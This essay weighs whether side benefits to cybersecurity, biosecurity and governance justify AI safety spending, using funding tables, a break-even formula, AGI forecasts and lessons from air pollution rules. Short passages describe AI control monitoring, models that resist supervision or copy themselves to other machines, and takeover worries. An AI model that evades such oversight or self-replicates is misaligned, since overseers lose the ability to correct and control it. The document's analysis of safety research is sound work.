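# Co-benefits of AI safety work and whether they justify the spending

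## What AI safety work is, what it costs, and what counts as a co-benefit

AI safety work is research, testing, engineering and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Many of its funders support it because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a potential AI system that matches or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows when or whether such a system will arrive, so critics can object that the money protects against something decades away. Defenders of the spending often answer that it is worthwhile regardless, because the same work also improves cybersecurity, biosecurity and the way societies make AI policy. These side benefits are called co-benefits, and the dispute is over how much of the spending they justify.

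Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the term for a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030.

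### The main kinds of work

Alignment research is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the objectives its developers intend. Supervision is the hard part, because people train a model partly by judging what it does, and they can miss its mistakes once it is more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence. In the first, developers try to improve the judging, using AI systems to help check the work of AI systems, and train the model on the better judgments. The second, called AI control, is a backup in case the first fails. Developers use methods from computer security to monitor the model and limit its access, as they would with an employee who might be a spy.

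Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to find out how it produces its outputs. A developer who could do this reliably could check the model without having to trust its answers.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as attack a network. The testers start from a concrete account of who might cause harm and how. They then build tasks that serve as proxies for the skills this would take, and choose a score at which misuse becomes a real possibility. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it needs no special safeguards. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards, and a "red team" acting as attackers tries to get around them.

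To guard against misuse, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run automatic classifiers that flag suspicious use, and may limit a risky model to vetted customers. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model altogether would be cleaner, but Shah and colleagues described this in 2025 as technically hard to achieve and likely to damage legitimate uses too.

Security of AI systems mostly means preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who has the weights can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Much of this work is ordinary computer security, but some is specific to AI companies, where many researchers need to work with the weights every day and security staff want as few people as possible to be able to access them on their own.

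Policy work covers standards, audits, incident reporting, legislation and the design of public institutions. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions only half of the picture, because competition can push every company towards lower standards. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern. It reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew a categorical promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure as one reason.

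People use "AI safety" to mean different selections from this list. Wallsten counts at least four meanings: alignment research, testing frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) for dangerous capabilities, reliability engineering for systems already in use, and designing institutions to govern frontier development. The definition has also broadened. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added "societal resilience" as a main area of safety research alongside risk assessment, development and control. Societal resilience includes faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure and the screening of commercial DNA orders, so under this definition AI safety covers part of cybersecurity and biosecurity.

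An older count of American research grants shows how much the choice of definition matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined a sample of computer science grants that the National Science Foundation made between 2018 and 2022. Programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI came to about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million that the foundation spent on AI. When the paper instead used abstracts to classify the AI grants by main topic, 10 to 15 percent of the money went to trustworthy AI, or about 18 percent including projects with only a partial focus on it. Its definition of trustworthy AI included fairness and privacy, which many safety researchers would leave out.

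### Direct benefits and co-benefits

The direct benefit of safety work is how much it reduces the risk from AGI-level systems. A co-benefit is a benefit of the same work that would be worth having even if AGI is never built. A method that only helps people supervise systems far more capable than themselves therefore has no co-benefits, no matter how well it works.

Whether a benefit counts as a co-benefit depends on the funder's aim. Suppose a funder wants to prevent loss of control of AGI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for the situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Fixing software flaws gives a system that resists supervision fewer ways out of the machines it runs on. The same repairs keep criminals out of hospital computers,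 which is a co-benefit for this funder. For a funder who wants to stop people from hacking with the help of AI, protecting hospitals is part of the purpose of the repairs.

Tests of AI models can also serve more than one purpose. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and judged the evidence for the danger "weakly plausible", largely because the experiments were too artificial to reveal much about real use. They also point out that some of the properties, such as persuasion and a system's ability to copy itself to other machines, matter for deliberate misuse, so money spent on measuring them is "multipurpose". A funder who commissions a persuasion test out of concern about loss of control also learns about AI-assisted fraud, and a consumer protection agency might commission the same test specifically to learn about fraud.

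The definitions above deal with this by holding the aim fixed. The main purpose is to lower risk from AGI-level systems, and any other benefit counts as a co-benefit. This fits current practice slightly awkwardly. Bengio and colleagues report a steep rise in misuse incidents, including cyber attacks, and many people in AI safety now work on that problem. They would call stopping such attacks their job, but here it counts as a co-benefit. The fixed aim is worth this awkwardness because, without it, the same stopped attack could be counted twice, as the purpose of the spending and as an added benefit.

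### Three claims that sound alike

People who cite co-benefits to defend spending on AI safety may be claiming that the co-benefits exist, that they lower the net cost of the work, or that they justify the spending by themselves. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million for research on containing AI agents, and the results also prevent $3 million of damage from ordinary break-ins. Preventing even one break-in would count as a co-benefit. The $3 million lowers the grant's net cost to $7 million, provided that the break-ins would have happened in the counterfactual baseline, meaning the world without the grant. But the co-benefits do not justify the grant by themselves. The direct benefit still has to be worth at least $7 million, so a donor who gives no weight to AGI should not make the grant. The grant would be no-regret spending only if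 its co-benefits reached $10 million and so covered its cost on their own. Even then, the donor might have a better use for the money.

*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, gives a respectable economic reason to expect co-benefits: society gains more from early-stage research than the company that pays for it does, so firms invest too little in subjects such as interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy. That is a good reason to believe that useful work is going undone, but it doesn't show whether the value of any particular programme exceeds its price.

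Benefits that arrive late can also be mistaken for co-benefits. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of AI and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest foundation funder, writes that most of the work "is worth doing even under long timelines". This need not be an appeal to co-benefits. If AGI comes late, alignment research from 2026 might still be useful when it does, and that direct benefit would then justify the work even if the co-benefits were zero.

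### What the work costs

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and said in September 2026 that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. An estimate of about $100 million for the whole field in 2024 still circulates, but it is out of date.

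The widest public count of charitable money is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which an online platform for charitable grants keeps up to date. Its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, look like this:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | For 2025, published grants from its AI fund and from a fund for global catastrophic risks |
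| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; the programme also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | For 2026, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | For 2026, an upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A plan from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | The fund's total across causes |
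| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | A first round of grants, results not yet public |
| Six smaller funders | about 32 | about 93 | Partly estimates |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 sum probably overstates what safety researchers will spend this year. Some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds the training organisation BlueDot Impact and BlueDot makes grants of its own, though Manifund does not think the overlaps change the overall picture. Large grants also run for several years. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress. Some of the money also goes to other causes. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86 percent of what the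 Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity.

Biosecurity is one of the fields where defenders of AI safety spending look for co-benefits. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The results of those grants come from biosecurity spending, so they should not be counted as co-benefits of AI safety spending.

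Governments spend much less through their specialised institutes. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations. The institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by the time of DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. It is due to receive £240 million over the four years to 2029/30, and UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same period.

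The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's wording for 2026, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts the centre's current budget at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. How much of the increase would fund safety is debatable, because its stated purposes are faster innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI. Other federal spending on AI is much larger. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* finds $7.2 billion obligated under federal AI contracts in its 2026 data, and Kovac (2026), in *U.S.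 pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports a pledge in July several hundred times the size of CAISI's budget. Japan and South Korea also have institutes, whose budgets would add to the total.

Company funding is the hardest part to measure. Manifund lists some gifts to outside researchers: computing power that the chipmaker Nvidia values at $250 million, spread over five years, for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents; $5 million from Mercor, which sells AI training data; and an industry fund of a little over $10 million that dates from 2023 and seems to be winding down. Companies also contribute to joint ventures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that also includes charitable money. None of these figures includes what AI developers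 spend on their own safety staff or the computing power those staff use. That spending could be larger than many of the amounts in the table. The definition of safety work is also least clear here, because a developer needs a model that follows instructions in order to sell it.

AI development attracts far more money than AI safety work. S&P Global (2026) counted $217.7 billion raised by generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, about twice the total for all of 2025. The $1.85 billion that charitable funders expect to give in all of 2026 is less than 1 percent of what those companies raised in six months. The comparison is loose, since investors' money also pays for sales and offices, and the charitable total leaves out the developers' own safety teams. The small share also doesn't show that safety work is underfunded, because that depends on what another dollar would achieve. But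 it does suggest that the spending outsiders can count is fairly modest, so co-benefits would need to be worth only roughly the low billions of dollars a year to cover it.

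## The argument for paying now even if AGI is far away

*AI Could Break Things*, a post about AI policy on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, gives a plain version of the argument from co-benefits. It argues that people who fear someone will use AI to make a pandemic virus should press for better ventilation, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and wastewater monitoring for new diseases. Governments have neglected these measures, which would also reduce illness from flu and Covid. Similarly, hacking and phone fraud existed before AI, and both have known partial remedies that nobody has got round to applying.

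Set out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and it could be decades away.
2. Some AI safety work reduces harms that do not depend on AGI.
3. These reductions are additional, meaning that they would not have happened without the spending.
4. They are large relative to what the work costs.
5. So the work is worth funding whatever one believes about AGI's arrival.

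Forecasts of AGI are relevant to premise 1. The evidence on premise 2 comes from fixing software flaws, containing AI agents, biosecurity and public participation in AI policy. Premise 3 is harder to test in any of these fields, because it requires judging what companies and governments would have done anyway. Economists face the same difficulty when they value the side benefits of air pollution rules. Premise 4 needs a break-even analysis, which calculates how large a benefit must be to justify the spending.

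Premise 4 is also vague about how large the co-benefits must be. The conclusion holds on every timeline only if they at least equal the cost. "Worth funding" means only that the work is better than leaving the money unspent.

### The formula

Let K be the cost of a piece of safety work and C its additional co-benefit. Let D be its direct benefit if AGI arrives while the work still matters, and p the probability that this happens. The work beats doing nothing if

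pD + C > K

The probability p multiplies D but not C, because the co-benefit comes whether or not AGI arrives. Both D and C are expected values, so a project that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points has a D of $1 billion.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a D of $1 billion. Without co-benefits, p must exceed 10 percent for the project to be worthwhile. If the project also brings $40 million of co-benefits, the expected direct benefit only has to cover the other $60 million, so the required p falls to 6 percent. In general, p must exceed (K − C)/D. Once C reaches $100 million, the required p is zero and the project is no-regret spending.

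The $40 million in co-benefits changes the decision only for donors whose p lies between 6 and 10 percent. A donor who puts p at 20 percent would have paid for the project anyway. One who puts it at 2 percent should still decline, because the direct benefit is then worth $20 million and the co-benefits raise the total to only $60 million.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to this kind of calculation altogether. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper basis. A car insurer can count past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Their estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of policies are just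 as uncertain, and that nobody can be sure whether some policies would help or hurt.

This is a serious problem for any project whose value lies mostly in pD. It is slightly reduced because a donor only has to decide whether p is above or below 6 percent, but estimates that differ by orders of magnitude will easily fall on both sides of that threshold. No-regret spending avoids the problem because the case for it doesn't depend on p. That is much of its appeal to people who distrust forecasts, though they still need a credible estimate of C.

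### How far apart the forecasts are

Recent forecasts of AGI, or of something close to it, range from 2027 to the middle of the century:

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich | AGI, without a definition | 2027 | October 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An "automated coder" that can replace the people who write an AI laboratory's code | 2028 | April 2026 |
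| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | AGI | 65% likely by 2028 | November 2026 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms a top-10-percent professional on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) | June 2026 |

The figures for Benaich, Kokotajlo and the expert panel come from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post about how to score AGI predictions when AGI has no definition. Hassabis's estimate comes from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and Legg's comes from the business outlet Inc. Russia. The panel's median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

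Some of this disagreement is about definitions. An automated coder could exist long before a machine that outperforms professionals in most office work, so Kokotajlo and the panel could both be right. A more extreme example comes from a large survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), who had language models draft the text and then checked it. The review also finds that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement.

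Individual forecasts also change quickly. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by the following October he had shortened this to two or three. In late 2025, Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. They regard the general shift towards earlier dates as a fairly robust signal and any specific date as a weak one.

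Hassabis and Legg may be biased, because their company sells AI and Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention. But company leaders' recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Company leaders overestimated progress only slightly. AI experts underestimated it, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. This is some reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but not a strong one, because skill at predicting the next year's progress may not carry over to a vaguely defined event that has never happened.

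A funder who accepts the panel's median of 2050 should not treat p as negligible either, because on that view AGI has a substantial chance of arriving in the 2030s or 2040s. The funder then needs to know whether work from 2026 would still be useful.

### Why long timelines can weaken the case

A donor might give AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 60 percent chance of arriving later. If the $100 million project stays useful indefinitely, p is 65 percent and the project is well worth funding. If the project is obsolete after ten years, p is only 5 percent, so the direct benefit is worth $50 million. The co-benefits add another $40 million, which leaves the donor with a net loss of $10 million.

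AI research can become outdated quickly. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects that its designers intended to be hard for years. The AI model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent when the test appeared in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and many later models scored so similarly that the test was barely useful for comparing them. Research on the internals of today's models could become even less useful if AGI requires a different kind of system, as some researchers who expect AGI in the 2050s or later believe.

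Rules can also become outdated. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source software, but later decided that it was too closely tailored to the conditions of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million, and developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them.

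Spending on people and institutions probably stays useful for longer. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination, because none of these depends on a particular design of AI. This is a plausible judgement, but the review doesn't measure how quickly these capacities decay, and an evaluation team that loses its funding for five years may have to start again.

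Very short timelines cause a different problem. If AGI arrives in 2028, a research programme that needs six years will finish too late, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the investments they discuss would not mature in time. A shorter timeline therefore does not always mean a higher p. For slow research that stays useful for years, p may be higher for a donor who expects AGI in 2040 than for one who expects it in 2028.

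Both problems matter less for co-benefits that come early. A fix for a flaw in hospital software prevents break-ins from the day the hospital installs it, and that benefit remains even if the research behind it later becomes useless. Other co-benefits expire. A test result for a model from 2026, for example, is of little use once people stop using that model.

### Defence that helps in any case

An early form of the argument concerns the order in which technologies appear. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. Buterin defended a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, writing that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed.

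Buterin calls this approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants people to build technology that makes defence easier relative to attack, without giving a central authority more power. In one of his scenarios, air filters and cheap virus detectors stop a pandemic that could have been five times worse than Covid. He also expects protective technology to be useful in ordinary life. Research on viruses that linger in the body might help treat long Covid, and solar panels with batteries supply clean energy as well as physical resilience.

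These would be worth having even without AGI, but most of them are not results of AI safety work. They count as benefits of a safety grant only if the grant funds them, or if someone else funds them only because of concern about AI.

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people in AI safety. They told him that building defences would be a fine plan if strong AI were fifty years away. But with AGI three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they argued, somebody also has to slow down the dangerous developments. He accepts that this calls for an answer and suggests legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. If he thought liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

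The two proposals differ sharply in their co-benefits. Liability for hijacked equipment would give its owners a reason to secure it, which would also keep out ordinary criminals. A worldwide limit on computing power would have almost no benefit unless dangerous AI appeared. Someone who comes to expect AGI soon might therefore move money from the work with the largest co-benefits to work with hardly any.

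### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that attempts to prevent anyone from obtaining a dangerous AI ability become more intrusive and less effective over time. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

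Toner calls the interval before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". During this interval, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the newest models' abilities into security software, and extend synthesis screening, which checks orders for custom DNA and the customers who place them. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

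The buffer can be lengthened by developers who delay the open release of a new ability, or by researchers who spot it earlier.

Uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had, serve the second purpose. Dangerous capability evaluations are therefore valuable regardless of AGI, provided somebody acts on the warnings.

Toner argues that societies have usually dealt with powerful tools in bad hands by adapting, but she is much less hopeful that this would work against AI systems that escape human control. Several new threats within a few years might also leave too little time to adapt. In her experience, advocates of tight restrictions often talk about hackers and terrorists when they are at least as worried about an AI takeover, because a takeover sounds wacky. Listeners then judge the restrictions as a response to hackers and find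 them excessive. Funders who cite co-benefits risk the same mistake, so those whose real reason is AGI should say so and not defend the whole budget by pointing to the part that stops fraud.

### What "no regret" means to Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at similar policies from the opposite direction. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and doubt that superintelligence is a useful guide to policy. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and divides the measures into four groups:

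- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building capacity, for example through research on AI risks, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI;
- promoting competition and open models, which would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

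The essay calls all of its measures except promoting competition and open models "no regret", because they would help whatever happens to AI. A measure can meet that standard without being worth its cost. An early warning system that costs $50 million and prevents $5 million of damage helps in every future, but it is a bad purchase if that is its only benefit. The essay gives no costs for its measures, so it supports premise 2 much better than premise 4.

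The authors returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their main evidence is the history of computer security. When worms spread across the internet, defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster fixes and payments to people who reported flaws. Tools that found flaws at a scale no human could match were freely available for years, and people came to use them mainly for defense. The authors admit that the transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a time. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and small public agencies at real risk.

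They also explain that governments underinvest in resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a restriction on AI companies may need only an executive order. This partly supports premise 3, since work that governments keep neglecting is likely to be additional when a donor pays for it. It also partly weakens the premise, because if the obstacle is a slow and divided government, a donor's money may not remove it.

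People can support such measures without sharing Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work on adaptation to complement changes to AI systems themselves. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, since an abnormal technology makes good defences more urgent. However, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with many AI safety funders about where the money should go. They think that treating bioterrorism as an AI risk and concentrating on AI-specific remedies would be "highly counterproductive", because the same defences work whether or not terrorists use AI.

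### Preparing for several futures

Sarma and colleagues make this case by distinguishing investments that are "robust across scenarios" from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. Expertise in evaluating AI systems is robust in this sense, while strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close.

The review also examines the popular argument that preparing too little for AGI does more harm than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe and obvious. If it arrives in 2050, the early spending has still produced skilled people and monitoring systems. The review finds this argument incomplete. Money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure because the research never happened.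 Taken to extremes, the argument would also justify almost any precaution.

The formula helps show what is wrong with the shortcut. K should include the losses a rule causes companies and researchers, as well as the salaries of the people who enforce it. A measure can also be useful in every scenario without being worth its cost in any of them. Sarma and colleagues say that robust investments "should be priorities regardless of timeline beliefs", but this recommendation is too strong because they don't compare the benefits with the costs.

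### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Most versions of the argument appeal to avoiding harm, but *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper from July, appeals to national and commercial self-interest. Jackson expects AI accidents to become routine because companies are putting unpredictable agents into already complex and tightly connected systems. A country's long-run success then depends on its net benefit from AI, meaning the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles accidents well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first.

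He illustrates this with two competitors, a winner who gets advanced AI first and a runner-up who gets it later but loses 5 percent less to accidents. If the benefits slightly exceed the costs, the runner-up eventually pulls ahead. If the costs slightly exceed the benefits, the winner's losses keep growing while the runner-up makes a small profit.

A small advantage in resilience is decisive only if accidents consume nearly all of AI's benefits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI brings each competitor benefits of 100 a year, and that the runner-up starts five years late but loses 5% less to accidents. If accidents cost the winner 90 a year, the winner nets 10 and the runner-up 14.5, so the runner-up catches up about 16 years after the winner's start. If accidents cost the winner only 10 a year, the yearly gains are 90 and 90.5, and catching up takes about 900 years. Jackson says that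 resilience is less critical in the favourable scenarios, and he thinks the incidents so far, whose costs have been modest, fit the most favourable one best. His illustration also leaves out the price of the resilience measures.

The paper is more useful on why companies may protect themselves too little. Jackson cites research on critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that a company may hesitate to invest in protection if its neighbours' failures can still bring it down. Outside funders would otherwise have little to add, since many of the paper's recommendations are ordinary good management that one would expect companies to pay for themselves, such as limiting what an AI agent can access, capping how fast it can act and keeping a way to work without it. Where companies do hesitate for this reason, money for shared defences could bring additional benefits.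 Only some of these would count as co-benefits, though, since his scenarios cover AGI and superintelligence as well as the agents that companies already use.

### When the side benefit becomes the purpose

It may be out of date to treat protection from today's harms as a by-product of AI safety work, as the discussion so far has done. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that losing control of AI may depend on AGI, but that large cyber attacks and new biological weapons do not. A system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere would be enough. After AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, stopping such break-ins looks like a central purpose of AI safety work rather than a co-benefit.

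The objection describes the field fairly, but it doesn't change the formula. A project that prevents $40 million of damage from present-day attacks is worth pD plus $40 million, whether the funder calls the $40 million a side benefit or the main goal.

Besides the risk of double counting, the new label makes it easier to undervalue the $40 million. Someone who moves it into D and then multiplies everything by a p of 6 percent will value it at $2.4 million, although the attacks are happening now and don't depend on AGI's arrival.

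The incidents can change the calculation because they change the facts behind C. More attacks mean more damage to prevent, which raises the possible benefit. But more attacks also give companies and governments a stronger reason to pay for protection without help from safety funders, and the benefit of whatever they would have done anyway has to be subtracted from the total.

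## How co-benefits are counted, and what air pollution rules teach

Economists have argued for decades about how to count the side benefits of public policies, most fiercely over air pollution. Five of their counting rules matter here. The rules also apply to intended benefits, but people break them more easily with co-benefits because few programmes are designed to measure their side effects.

- Measure against the counterfactual baseline. If a grant pays for a security fix that the software's vendor would have released six months later, the additional benefit is six months of protection.
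- Count what the next dollar does. If the first $1 million finds 50 software flaws and the second finds five, a donor deciding on the second million should count five flaws, although the average is more than 27.
- Credit each gain once. If a laboratory safety programme and a vaccine fund both claim the same prevented outbreak, worth $20 million, the two together have still produced only $20 million.
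- Count side harms. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, mention a 2010 rule for American cement plants that increased their electricity use, and the government's analysis included the harm from the extra carbon dioxide.
- Say who receives the benefit. A flood barrier that prevents $10 million of damage may protect a poor district or a row of holiday homes.

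Double counting is a common mistake when programmes overlap. Suppose air filters alone would prevent 60 infections in a hospital, a vaccine alone would also prevent 60, and the two together would prevent 80. Adding up the separate results gives 120, which is 40 too many. Once the hospital has one measure, adding the other prevents only 20 more infections. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had this problem in 2011 with two power plant rules whose value came mostly from lower sulphur dioxide emissions, so it also estimated the health benefits of the two rules combined.

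Averages can similarly mislead when a programme's size can vary. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of draft federal instructions for such analyses, recommends reporting the total net benefit of each version of a rule and how much it changes from one level of strictness to the next. A large total can hide a final increase in strictness that costs more than the benefits it adds.

Asking who benefits also affects the baseline. Whittington, commenting on the same draft in 2023, pointed out that an analyst who wants to know how flood protection affects different income groups must first forecast each group's flood risk without it. Who benefits can also change a charitable funder's decision. Spending to improve a bank's security may mostly save its shareholders money, which is a real gain but probably not one the funder wanted to pay for.

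### Co-benefits in climate policy

The term "co-benefits" became common in debates about climate change. Burning coal or oil releases carbon dioxide along with soot, sulphur dioxide and other pollutants that damage the lungs and heart, so a country that burns less fuel to protect the climate also gets cleaner air. In its 2001 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, used "ancillary benefits" for the side effects of policies aimed only at the climate and "co-benefits" for the benefits of policies with several purposes. Most people now use the terms interchangeably.

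West, Smith and colleagues (2013) made one of the best-known estimates of the health gains in *Co-benefits of mitigating global greenhouse gas emissions for future air quality and human health*. They compared a future in which the world limits its emissions with a reference scenario without climate policy. They used a global atmospheric model to estimate the levels of fine particles and ozone in both futures, and epidemiological studies to convert the differences into deaths. They estimated that climate policy would avoid about 500,000 premature deaths in 2030, 1.3 million in 2050 and 2.2 million in 2100, with an uncertainty of roughly 40 percent either way. They valued the avoided deaths at $50 to $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, which exceeds the marginal cost of cutting emissions in 2030 and 2050.

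If this is right, much climate policy would be worth its cost even if climate change were harmless. But the result depends on the baseline of existing pollution controls. If a country already fits filters to its power plants for health reasons, its climate policy will prevent fewer deaths.

Co-benefits have the same appeal in climate policy as in AI safety. A government that cuts carbon emissions pays now for a climate benefit spread over the whole world and many decades, while its own citizens get cleaner air almost at once. West and colleagues could draw on decades of research into what air pollution does to the body, an advantage that people estimating the co-benefits of AI safety work lack.

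### The Mercury and Air Toxics Standards

The hardest case for the counting rules is when nearly all of the benefit is a side benefit. In December 2011, the EPA finalised the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limit the mercury and other toxic substances that coal and oil power plants release. The equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles, as Legal Planet's *Mercury Rising* (2015) explains. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. Some come straight from the chimney, and others form in the air from sulphur dioxide.

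The annual figures for 2016 in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011), in 2007 dollars, were:

| | With later benefits discounted at 3% a year | With later benefits discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $9.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Benefits from less mercury, as far as EPA could price them | $4 million to $6 million | $0.5 million to $1 million |
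| All priced benefits, mostly from fewer fine particles | $37 billion to $90 billion | $33 billion to $81 billion |

Including the benefits of reducing particle pollution, the total benefits were three to nine times the cost. The priced benefits from reducing mercury alone were at most 1/1,600 of the cost.

The $6 million figure for mercury is so small partly because it covers only one kind of harm. Mercury builds up in fish and can damage the developing brain. EPA estimated that the rule would save about 510 IQ points nationwide among children exposed through freshwater fish caught for recreation, and it valued those points by the earnings the children would otherwise lose. It did not put a dollar value on mercury's possible effects on the heart, on harm to wildlife or on the other toxic substances in the rule.

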